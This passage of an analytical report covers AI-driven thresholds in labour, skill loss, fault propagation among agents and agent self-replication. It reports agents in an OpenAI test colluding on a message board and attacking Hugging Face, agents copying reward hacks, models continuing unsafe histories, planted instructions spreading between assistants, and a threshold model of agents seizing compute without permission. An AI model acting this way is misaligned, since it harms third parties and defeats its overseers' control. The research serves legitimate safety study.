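Another reason AI might displace people faster than engines displaced horses is that a new version of a general AI model reaches millions of users in many occupations on the same day, whereas engineers had to build different machines for pumping, hauling and ploughing. AI could then cross many small thresholds at nearly the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that each occupation still needs its own products and reorganisation. I think the two sides should disagree mainly about how much of that work AI can do for itself,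 which is closely tied to whether AI can automate AI research.

Past forecasts do little to settle this question. In 2021 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and it concerns what AI can do rather than its economic effects.

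### What has happened so far

The Remote Labor Index comes close to measuring direct competition between AI and people. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

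A client doesn't need a success rate near 100% to benefit. Suppose a client tries AI first and hires a person only if the result isn't good enough. If the person charges h, the AI attempt costs a, and checking it costs k, then trying AI first saves money when the success rate is above

(a + k) / h

If AI costs almost nothing, trying it at a 2.5% success rate is worthwhile only when checking its work costs less than 2.5% of the professional's fee, which must be rare. At 41.3%, checking can cost up to about two fifths of the fee. Many projects could have become worth trying with AI within thirteen months. The calculation leaves out delays and the harm from bad work that passes the check, so some clients will reasonably wait for a higher success rate.

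Use by businesses has risen much more slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These surveys count a firm that uses AI once every two weeks the same as one that has reorganized around it, so they could miss a complete switch in one department.

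*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar contrast inside companies. Executives told Mollick that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the company as a whole had no such gain. He thinks this is largely because AI works well with individuals and badly with groups. The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the distinction Imas and colleagues draw between competence and coordination.

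The evidence so far fits what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it also fits what Jones would expect just before a crossover. Horses, for example, were still widely used in 1915, shortly before machines replaced them. We can't tell from slow adoption which view is right unless we also know how close the remaining buyers are to their break-even points.

### Could people lose the skill to fill the gaps?

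Gap-filling works only if people stay able to do the tasks AI leaves to them. In some models from 2026 that don't assume this, human skill can collapse once reliance on AI passes a critical level.

In *The enrichment paradox*, whose simulation put the steepest fall at an AI capability of about 0.85, human skill H changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People learn only from work they do themselves, and they learn more slowly when they have little skill to build on. Delegation grows whenever AI is better than the person, and social pressure adds to it. Less skill therefore leads to more delegation, which leads to less practice and still less skill. Average skill in the simulation was above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but only 0.16 when AI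 capability reached 0.90.

The collapse depends heavily on how the model treats delegation. A person with no skill who delegates everything stays in that state even if the AI is very weak, because the AI still performs better than they would. People in the model also never notice their skill slipping and decide to practise. When the simulation required people to do 20% of tasks without AI, average skill at an AI capability of 0.90 rose from 0.159 to 0.305.

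The paper estimates β from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots, but it has only one observation of skill loss in each field, and any forgetting rate can be made to fit a single observation. It also fits the learning equation to maths scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Because that test takes adoption as given, it leaves out the feedback that produces the threshold. The paper accepts that current evidence supports its decay rates but not the threshold, which it calls a hypothesis.

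Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, reaches a similar result by another route. Here z is people's capacity to handle unfamiliar problems, and s is the amount of exploring they do, such as diagnosing faults and testing alternatives:

dz/dt = ηs·z^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The constants η and ρ set how fast capacity grows and decays. AI that supplies answers reduces s. In Battu's example, s is 0.85 minus 0.6 times the intensity of AI use, with η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2. The middle column below shows the level at which capacity settles, calculated from these values. The last column repeats the calculation with γ = 1.

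| Intensity of AI use | Capacity if γ = 2 | Capacity if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |

With γ = 2, capacity collapses when AI use passes about 0.583, whereas with γ = 1 it keeps declining as AI use rises but never collapses. The collapse depends on assuming that γ is above 1, meaning that skill is disproportionately hard to rebuild when little of it is left. Battu argues that this is because learners need mentors and established routines. This is plausible, but he chose the values to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data.

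Recovery is also easier in this example than the word "collapse" suggests. If people stopped using AI, capacity would return to 0.95 on its own unless it had already fallen below about 0.05. The result reverses if AI encourages people to explore more, for instance by offering competing hypotheses and asking the user to judge them.

Battu proposes an experiment to test for lasting damage. Researchers would bring teams to the same current level of AI use by different routes, some after long periods of heavy use, and then give them unfamiliar problems to solve without AI. If the teams did equally well whatever their history, the model would be unnecessary. If heavy past users did worse and targeted retraining closed the gap, that would be evidence for the model.

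## How close are networks of AI agents to self-sustaining spread?

Reviewers usually check AI agents' work one piece at a time, and each piece can look fine while a fault passes from one to the next. The fault can keep spreading only if its reproduction number, R = qκ, is above one, where q is the chance that it crosses a link between agents and κ is the average number of further links it then reaches. In 2026, researchers measured κ for some groups of agents and adoption rates for others, and one team estimated R in simulations. None of them measured both q and κ in the same working system, so we don't know how close real deployments are to the threshold.

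### A fault that survives its own repair

*A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) applies percolation to software written by coding agents. Each node is a change, which is a set of edits that an agent proposes to a repository (the shared store of a project's code). Two changes are linked if they are open at the same time and modify at least one of the same files.

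Russo gives a hypothetical example of a billing program whose specification says that a billing period includes its first and last days. One agent's change accidentally leaves out the last day, and its tests miss the mistake because they only check dates in the middle of the month. A second agent is working in the same file, adding a function that counts the days in a period. When the second agent updates its copy with the first agent's code, its test fails because the two functions disagree. It makes the test pass by leaving out the last day as well, so the program now counts 30 days in March. Undoing the first change would no longer fix the count, because the second change contains its own copy of the error. A third change that uses the day count to calculate charges could also pick up the error.

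This differs from a case where many changes fail because they all rely on one broken piece of code. Repairing that piece fixes all of them, so nothing has spread.

A fault crosses a link only if the second agent encounters the faulty code, builds the error into its own work and gets that work past review. Russo's q is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If these were 20%, 10% and 50%, q would be 1%.

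### Where the thresholds are low

Russo calculated κ from public records of 33,105 changes that coding agents submitted to 2,731 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. In 1,972 of the repositories, no two changes were linked. In another 287, no change had more than one link, so a fault could spread at most one step. The table covers the other 472. Its first three rows give medians, and its last two columns show the R implied by two assumed values of q.

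| Repositories | κ | Threshold for q | R if q = 1% | R if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 472 | 1.8 | 56% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 127 with at least 30 changes | 5.4 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 29 with at least 100 changes | 13.3 | 7.5% | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| The most heavily linked one | 283 | 0.35% | 2.8 | 14 |

In a typical repository from this group, a fault would have to cross more than half of the links it met to keep spreading. But most of the work happens in other repositories. Thirteen repositories had thresholds below 5%, so in the model, a fault that crossed one link in twenty would keep spreading in any of them. These thirteen contained 14,080 changes, or 42.5% of the total.

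One company's product wrote 95.9% of the changes in those thirteen repositories, compared with 65.8% of all changes, so the result partly describes how people used that product. The number of changes in a repository correlated only weakly with κ (0.29 among repositories with at least 30 changes), so someone who tracked only how much work the agents did could easily miss the repositories closest to the threshold.

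The main unknown is q, the share of links that faults cross, which Russo did not measure. A threshold of 5% is alarming if q is 10% but reassuring if it is 0.1%. In a pilot, Russo tried to insert known faults into twenty recorded pairs of linked changes. Russo could reconstruct seventeen of the pairs, but none gave a valid measurement, and the pilot showed that a recorded change can't react to a fault as a working agent would.

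The values of κ are also uncertain, partly because Russo's network leaves out the order of events. Suppose change A overlaps with B, and B with C, but A closes before C opens. If a fault passes on only when a change merges into the main code, it can travel from A to C but not from C to A. No repository ever had more than 139 changes open at once, so a merging change could pass its fault to at most 138 others. If faults spread only in this way, a κ of 283 is at least double the true value.

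Some links may rarely carry faults. About 45% of links involved no code file, and in the most heavily linked repository, 96% ran through documentation and automated-testing files. Still, when Russo counted only code files, ten of the thirteen repositories stayed below 5%. Other omissions make the danger look smaller than it is. The records exclude changes written by people, and the model excludes faults that spread through code in other files or reach changes opened after the faulty code has merged.

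Overloaded reviewers could also cause failures to rise suddenly as agents do more work at once, so such a rise wouldn't prove the model right. Russo suggests comparing repositories that have similar review capacity but different patterns of links. If faults are spreading along links, failures should climb at a lower workload in repositories where the links concentrate on a few changes. If overloaded reviewers are the cause, failures should climb at about the same workload in all the repositories.

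### Agents that should have had no links

Russo could count links because repositories record which files each change modifies. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI formed unplanned links during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

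| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted |
| Six hours later | 76 agents have posted |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches more sets of agents, and many of them join the board |
| 11 July | The share of active board users taking part in the attack rises from about 20% to over 90% |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
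| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

If the agents had been isolated as intended, κ and R would both have been zero, however readily the agents copied each other. A board with 1,200 users allows contact between about 720,000 pairs. The safety of the design depended on the assumption that the agents were isolated, which turned out to be false.

### Did the message board cross a threshold?

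The early growth doesn't look much like a chain reaction. In the first three hours 53 agents posted, and in the next three only 23 more did. If each agent had been recruiting others at a steady rate, more newcomers should have posted in the second three hours than in the first.

The board may have worked more like a contaminated well, which can sicken people who never meet, than a contagious disease. The agents had similar problems and were looking for help in the same place. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, though that group made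 up only 22% of the test.

Agents also created boards independently of each other. The founder of the main board didn't know that another had started about five hours earlier. Earlier boards dated back to May, and OpenAI erased one in early July when it rebuilt the service that agents were using to communicate. New boards appeared the day after the tests resumed. This suggests that the test conditions made a board likely whether or not the idea spread from agent to agent.

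The agents launched on 10 and 11 July explain some of the later growth. If every agent has the same fixed chance of finding a board, launching more agents brings in more users without contagion. To show contagion, researchers would have to find that an agent's chance of joining rose as the board got busier, after allowing for how hard its task was and how long it ran.

The sudden rise in participation on 11 July is better evidence that agents influenced each other, but they may simply have been responding to the same news, just as the people in Weber's street opened their umbrellas because of the rain. The rise began after one agent confirmed a technical breakthrough, which made the attack look more promising to everyone on the board at once.

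However, there is good evidence of some direct influence. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, but then took the action after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It lists agents adopting each other's goals as one of four kinds of misalignment that contributed to the incident. Other agents saw the same board but refused to take part.

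Goals did pass between agents, but I don't think the incident shows that participation had to reach a critical level before it could sustain itself. Showing that would require comparing similar groups with fewer agents or fewer contacts, and there was only one such episode. We also can't tell how far participation would have gone. So many agents stopped at once on 12 July that Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down.

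### Exposure and adoption

An agent that sees an unsafe plan may still reject it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, measured adoption separately from exposure by controlling what each agent saw. The study gave each model three versions of 20 scenarios, in areas such as finance, medical communication and software releases. The first version was an ordinary task, and the second asked directly for a harmful action. In the third, the model inherited an unfinished work history in which the same harmful action was the next step, along with the instruction "Continue". A run counted as harmful only if the model carried out the action.

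| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 Flash carried out 10% of the harmful actions when asked directly, but 40% when they looked like work already in progress. The end of the history seems to matter most. DeepSeek V4 Flash did nothing harmful when it received the first quarter, half or three quarters of a history, but its rate of harmful actions rose to 85% when it received the whole history, including the final action waiting to run. In the runs with partial histories, it timed out or left the task unresolved, so those results don't show that it resisted.

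These percentages are rough because each model tried each version of a scenario only once. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The histories also came from a model modified to refuse less often, so they may differ from those that agents produce naturally.

The gap between the first and last columns explains why testing agents one at a time can miss the risk of spread. Imagine two models that each start an unsafe plan on one task in 1,000. After seeing such a plan, the first model adopts it 10% of the time and the second 50%. If evaluators gave each model 1,000 tasks to do alone, they would expect one failure from each and could not tell the models apart. Now suppose that three other agents read the work of every affected agent:

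| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans started in 10,000 tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of adopting a plan after seeing it | 10% | 50% |
| R with three readers | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| What one unsafe plan leads to | 1.4 cases on average | Possible spread through much of the population |

Training that halved the rate of new unsafe plans would halve the number of chances for an outbreak but leave R at 1.5.

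If the adoption rates that Wu and colleagues measured held at every step, R would reach one at between 1.1 and 2.5 readers per affected agent. But they warn against estimating R this way, because they tested only one step and don't know whether an agent that adopts a plan would produce a history that persuades the next one.

They also looked for unplanned routes between agents that were supposed to be separate. They could pass data between two environments that looked isolated when using the default settings of one tool for testing coding agents. The same kind of transfer failed in another tool because each environment had its own network.

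### Cheating that spreads through a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied more than a single step. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. The rules prohibited code aimed at particular tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for each round it took part in, and most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

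Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. To find out how many examples it took, Vaid changed the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
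| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the effect came from the first cheat, so this is closer to a simple contagion than a complex one. The formula R = qκ should therefore be a better guide than models in which each agent cheats only after a certain share of its neighbours have.

GPT-5.6 Luna's 44% in the first column is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced much of this kind of difference to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Among agents that hadn't seen any others cheat, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it. A small change in wording can therefore greatly increase the number of new cases even if the agents and their links stay the same.

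Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, which Russo would call an exposure, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of its six neighbours. Each network had 65 planted agents, one that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. The other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat, and no work was labelled "accepted". Across these networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

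On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but not all of this was copying. In a network with 191 free agents, 11% is about 21 cheaters, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. At least 15 agents must therefore have cheated without seeing its code, a much higher rate of cheating without copying than the overall 2%. A likely cause is that agents saw others fail. In a follow-up experiment, 14% cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. As on the OpenAI message board, a task that agents couldn't complete honestly led to some of the bad behaviour without any copying.

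A rough calculation suggests that copying could have sustained itself too. Cheating that reaches an agent along one link can spread along five others, and on average about 3.7 of those lead to free agents. If each of these agents had a 44% chance of copying, R would be about 1.6. But 44% is probably too high for a single contact, because some of the agents had several cheating neighbours. On the other hand, agents got a new chance to copy in every round.

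On the second problem, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, although the networks again contained a planted cheater. So the same kind of agents with the same number of links can be above the threshold on one task and far below it on another. An evaluator who had tested only the second problem would have concluded that these networks were safe.

When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In the team experiments, the timing of the warning also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

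The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. If half the agents in a randomly mixed network never copied, R would halve, so including resistant models could keep a network below the threshold. Assuming that a whole family of models is resistant would be risky, though. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

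### Counting who passes it on

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports estimates of R from simulations of personal AI assistants whose users exchanged ordinary files such as reports and notes. The assistants couldn't contact each other directly. The researchers planted harmful instructions in a few files and tracked which assistants picked them up and passed them on in files of their own. In each of twelve larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted files, the instructions reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants.

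Each assistant affected early on passed the instructions to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. This average, R, fell below one as the simulation ran out of unaffected assistants. The total number of affected assistants grew in nearly a straight line, by about one every two time steps, because a group of only 30 left little room for growth to accelerate. The total therefore gave no sign that R had started above one.

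Averaging over the whole outbreak would have hidden it too. Every case after the first few has one source, so the average number of cases passed on must end up just below one. For example, if an outbreak starts with three cases and reaches 27, those 27 cases caused 24 new ones, an average of about 0.9. R therefore has to be estimated from the early cases.

The spread was also very uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53% did not pass the instructions on, while the most active 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. If chance alone had determined the spread, following a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9, about 41% would not have passed them on. The figures are closer to a geometric distribution, which has more zeros and more large values. With R at 1.7, an outbreak that starts from one case has about a 31% chance of dying out under the Poisson distribution and 59% under the geometric one.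 If a single fault planted in a test disappears, that is therefore weak evidence that R is below one.

Exposure limited the spread more than adoption did. When an unaffected assistant read a file containing the instructions, it adopted them 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained the instructions. Files also stayed dangerous for a long time. One kept affecting new readers over 41 time steps and led, directly or through later files, to 22 of the 30 cases in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have read the file again.

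These values of R come from a deliberate attack under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the planted instructions separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. An accidental error in a report wouldn't be tuned this way, so it would presumably spread less well.

### The missing measurements

Combining κ from one study with q from another could overstate R. In the thirteen repositories with low thresholds, κ was above 20. Multiplying that by an adoption rate of 40% from the Tencent scenarios would give an R of at least 8. But Wu and colleagues guaranteed that every agent saw the unsafe plan, and no reviewer checked the result. In a real repository, an agent may never encounter the faulty code, and a reviewer may catch the error.

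Rough guesses at the missing probabilities are also too imprecise to establish whether R is above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining spread. Suppose κ is 50 and the best estimate of q is 1%, which makes R 0.5. If each of the three probabilities behind q could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, q could be wrong by a factor of eight, and R could be between about 0.06 and 4.

These studies also don't measure how often a first fault arises in ordinary use, or how long an affected agent keeps passing it on before someone corrects the agent or it corrects itself. Vaid's results hint that the duration depends on what the agent remembers. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect had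 gone.

None of the studies followed a naturally occurring fault through several agents in everyday use while recording every agent exposed to it. Incident reports tend to focus on the agents that adopted the fault, but to estimate q, researchers also need to count the agents that were exposed to it and didn't adopt it.

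## Can more copies of an unchanged model cross a threshold?

A company can run a thousand copies of an AI model one month and a million the next. The model's benchmark scores stay the same, so its capability curve is flat. But behaviour too rare to appear in testing may start to appear in use, and copies that cooperate may do things that none could do alone. Rare behaviour mostly grows in proportion to the number of copies, but cooperation can make some tasks possible only once there are enough copies.

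### Rare behaviour at scale

If a behaviour has a chance p of occurring in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a one-in-a-million behaviour, this gives:

| Runs | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

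The expected number of events is np, so ten times as many runs bring ten times as many events on average. If each event does a similar amount of harm, total harm rises in proportion to the number of runs, and there is no threshold.

The last column matters more when a single event is enough for serious harm, for example if one agent publishes a dangerous file that nobody can withdraw. But even the chance of at least one such event rises fairly gradually, from 10% at about 105,000 runs to 90% at about 2.3 million, a 22-fold increase in use. The harm may still come as a surprise, because developers test a model on far fewer runs than its users make.

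Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each make 1,000 runs, and each company has a one-in-1,000 chance of using instructions that trigger the behaviour in one run out of 1,000. The average rate per run is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one event falls from 63% to 47% because the events cluster within companies.

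### Forecasting the riskiest query

Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small tests. For each query, they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer when asked that query once. This probability is informative even if the model never gives a harmful answer during the test, because a chance of one in 10,000 is more worrying than one in a billion.

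They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest test queries, on a scale from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for events such as record floods. If the line holds, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. It should therefore be 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000, a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400.

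Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

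The method relies on the line staying straight and on the test including the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) checked it on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the harmful behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Extrapolating from ordinary prompts cannot reveal how a model will respond to an unusual kind of prompt if its responses to ordinary prompts contain no evidence of it.

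A developer can also replay recent conversations with the new model to predict how often it will fail after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and most of their predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. Their least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was how often it would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. They also warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

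Researchers can estimate the probability of rarer events by making them more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes this method using deliberately unsafe versions of a model. It can estimate a harmful-output probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing at least one such output.

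### Why small populations can die out

In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing toxic silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now use the term "Allee effect" when members of a population do better because there are more of them. If the effect is weak, small populations grow more slowly than larger ones. If it is strong, a population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it.

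Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to AI agents that take over computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. Let N be the number of agents taking part. In each interval of length τ, every agent makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability s and adds *a* new agents on average. Meanwhile the population loses a share μ of its members, because somebody shuts them down or their computing budgets run out. Then

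τ · dN/dt = N(*a*s − μ)

The population grows if the success rate s is above the break-even rate μ/*a*, or equivalently if the reproduction number R = *a*s/μ is above one. Doubling the number of agents doubles both gains and losses, so there is no critical population size. If the agents aren't capable enough for a small population to grow, adding more copies won't make it grow.

Now suppose the agents work together on one shared attempt per interval, and a success lets each of them add *a* more agents. The equation is the same except that s becomes s(N), which rises with the number of agents, N. R therefore also rises with N and can exceed 1 without any agent becoming more capable.

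To find s(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work but resolves only a constant share of the remaining failures. If the agents divide the work without waste, this gives

s(N) = 1 − (1 − s₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where s₀ is the success rate that testers measured with N₀ agents. The exponent β is the collaboration gain. A gain of 0.035 means that each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by 2.4%. Setting s(N) equal to the break-even rate gives the critical population size:

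N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − s₀) / (1 − μ/*a*)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. The chance of failure has to fall from 0.9 to 0.8, so the critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table follows this example, assuming that *a* is 1 and μ is 0.2.

| Agents | Success rate | R | Average growth per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
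| 16 | 10% | 0.50 | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.41 | +8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | 1.94 | +19% |

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink by a tenth in every interval. Just above the threshold, the population would grow slowly, so crossing it might not look like an explosion at first.

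### How fragile is the number 463?

Crawley and Tanaka chose these values to illustrate the model. They don't claim that current agents have a threshold at 463, or that they are near one. Small changes to any of the inputs move the answer a long way:

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.05 | about 170 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.02 | about 5,800 |
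| 16 agents succeed 12% of the time | about 240 |
| 16 agents succeed 8% of the time | about 870 |
| Break-even rate of 15% | about 80 |
| Break-even rate of 30% | about 21,000 |

The gain matters so much because the formula raises a number to the power 1/β. Measuring success precisely also takes many attempts. With 900 attempts by teams of 16, the margin of error on a 10% success rate is still about two percentage points. The critical size could then be anywhere from 240 to 870, even if evaluators knew the other inputs exactly.

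Chance makes the threshold even less sharp, because the equation tracks only the average population. With *a* = 1 and μ = 0.2, a successful interval multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failed one multiplies it by 0.8. At the break-even success rate of 20%, the average stays level, but a run with one success in five intervals ends with 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 74%, of the agents it started with. A few lucky runs keep the average up while most runs shrink. A typical run grows only if the success rate is above about 27.5%, which takes roughly 7,800 agents. The gap between the 20% and 27.5% rates is much smaller if each success adds only a few agents. Luck can also help a population that is too small to break even on average. For example, 300 agents have a 19% chance of growing to 540 in a single interval.

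### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that there are always more computers to take over. If they become scarce, *a* falls as the population grows, which eventually stops the growth. This removes the threshold only if computers become scarce before the population reaches the critical size.

Assuming a constant loss rate is more doubtful, because a large group of agents is probably easier to notice than a small one. In the example, the first doubling of the population raises the success rate by about 2.2 percentage points, and later doublings raise it by less. If each doubling also raised the loss rate by 2.2 points, the success rate would stay below the loss rate, and no population would be large enough to grow. But a very large group might overwhelm the people trying to shut it down, which would lower the loss rate and make growth easier.

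The third assumption is that agents can combine their work without losing any output to coordination. Experiments with teams of AI agents give good reason to doubt this. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that expanding a team from 10 to 20 o3-mini agents raised its output from 103 tasks to 187, so each agent completed slightly fewer tasks on average. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with team size and then fell, and the best size depended on the task. *Silo-Bench* (2026) found that the models it tested were largely unable to coordinate in teams of 50 to 100 agents.

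Crawley and Tanaka work through three kinds of friction in an appendix, keeping the other values in their example the same:

| How useful work grows with the population | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion to N | Above 463 |
| More slowly, as N^0.72 | Above about 1,700 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | Above about 550 |
| Rises, then falls because of congestion | Between about 760 and 2,600 |

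With a bottleneck, there is no critical size if the gain is below about 0.026. Congestion matters less if surplus agents can stay idle. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), the quality of a team's work hardly changed between 64 and 256 agents, and about 45% of the agents in the largest team chose to stay idle. Friction can therefore move or remove the threshold, depending on its form.

### Sixteen agents and ten thousand

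These experiments mostly used older or smaller models. Newer models can work in much larger groups, at least on mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running at once solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first ones started.

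This shows that thousands of agents can take part in a successful joint effort, but not how much the extra agents helped. OpenAI didn't report how a smaller group of the same agents would have done. It also switched to a better-trained version of the model during the effort and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

The published evidence on cyberattacks covers far smaller groups. As of October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka reported that OpenAI's multi-agent results in this area stopped at 16 agents. Those results come from *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), which gives scores for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can show that a known software flaw is exploitable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% alone and 74.3% with four coordinated agents.

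Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to the scores for 1, 4 and 16 agents and found gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With gains in that range, the critical size in their example would be between about 90 and 1,800. But each fit uses only three points, and exploiting a known flaw is only one part of setting up a new agent on someone else's computer.

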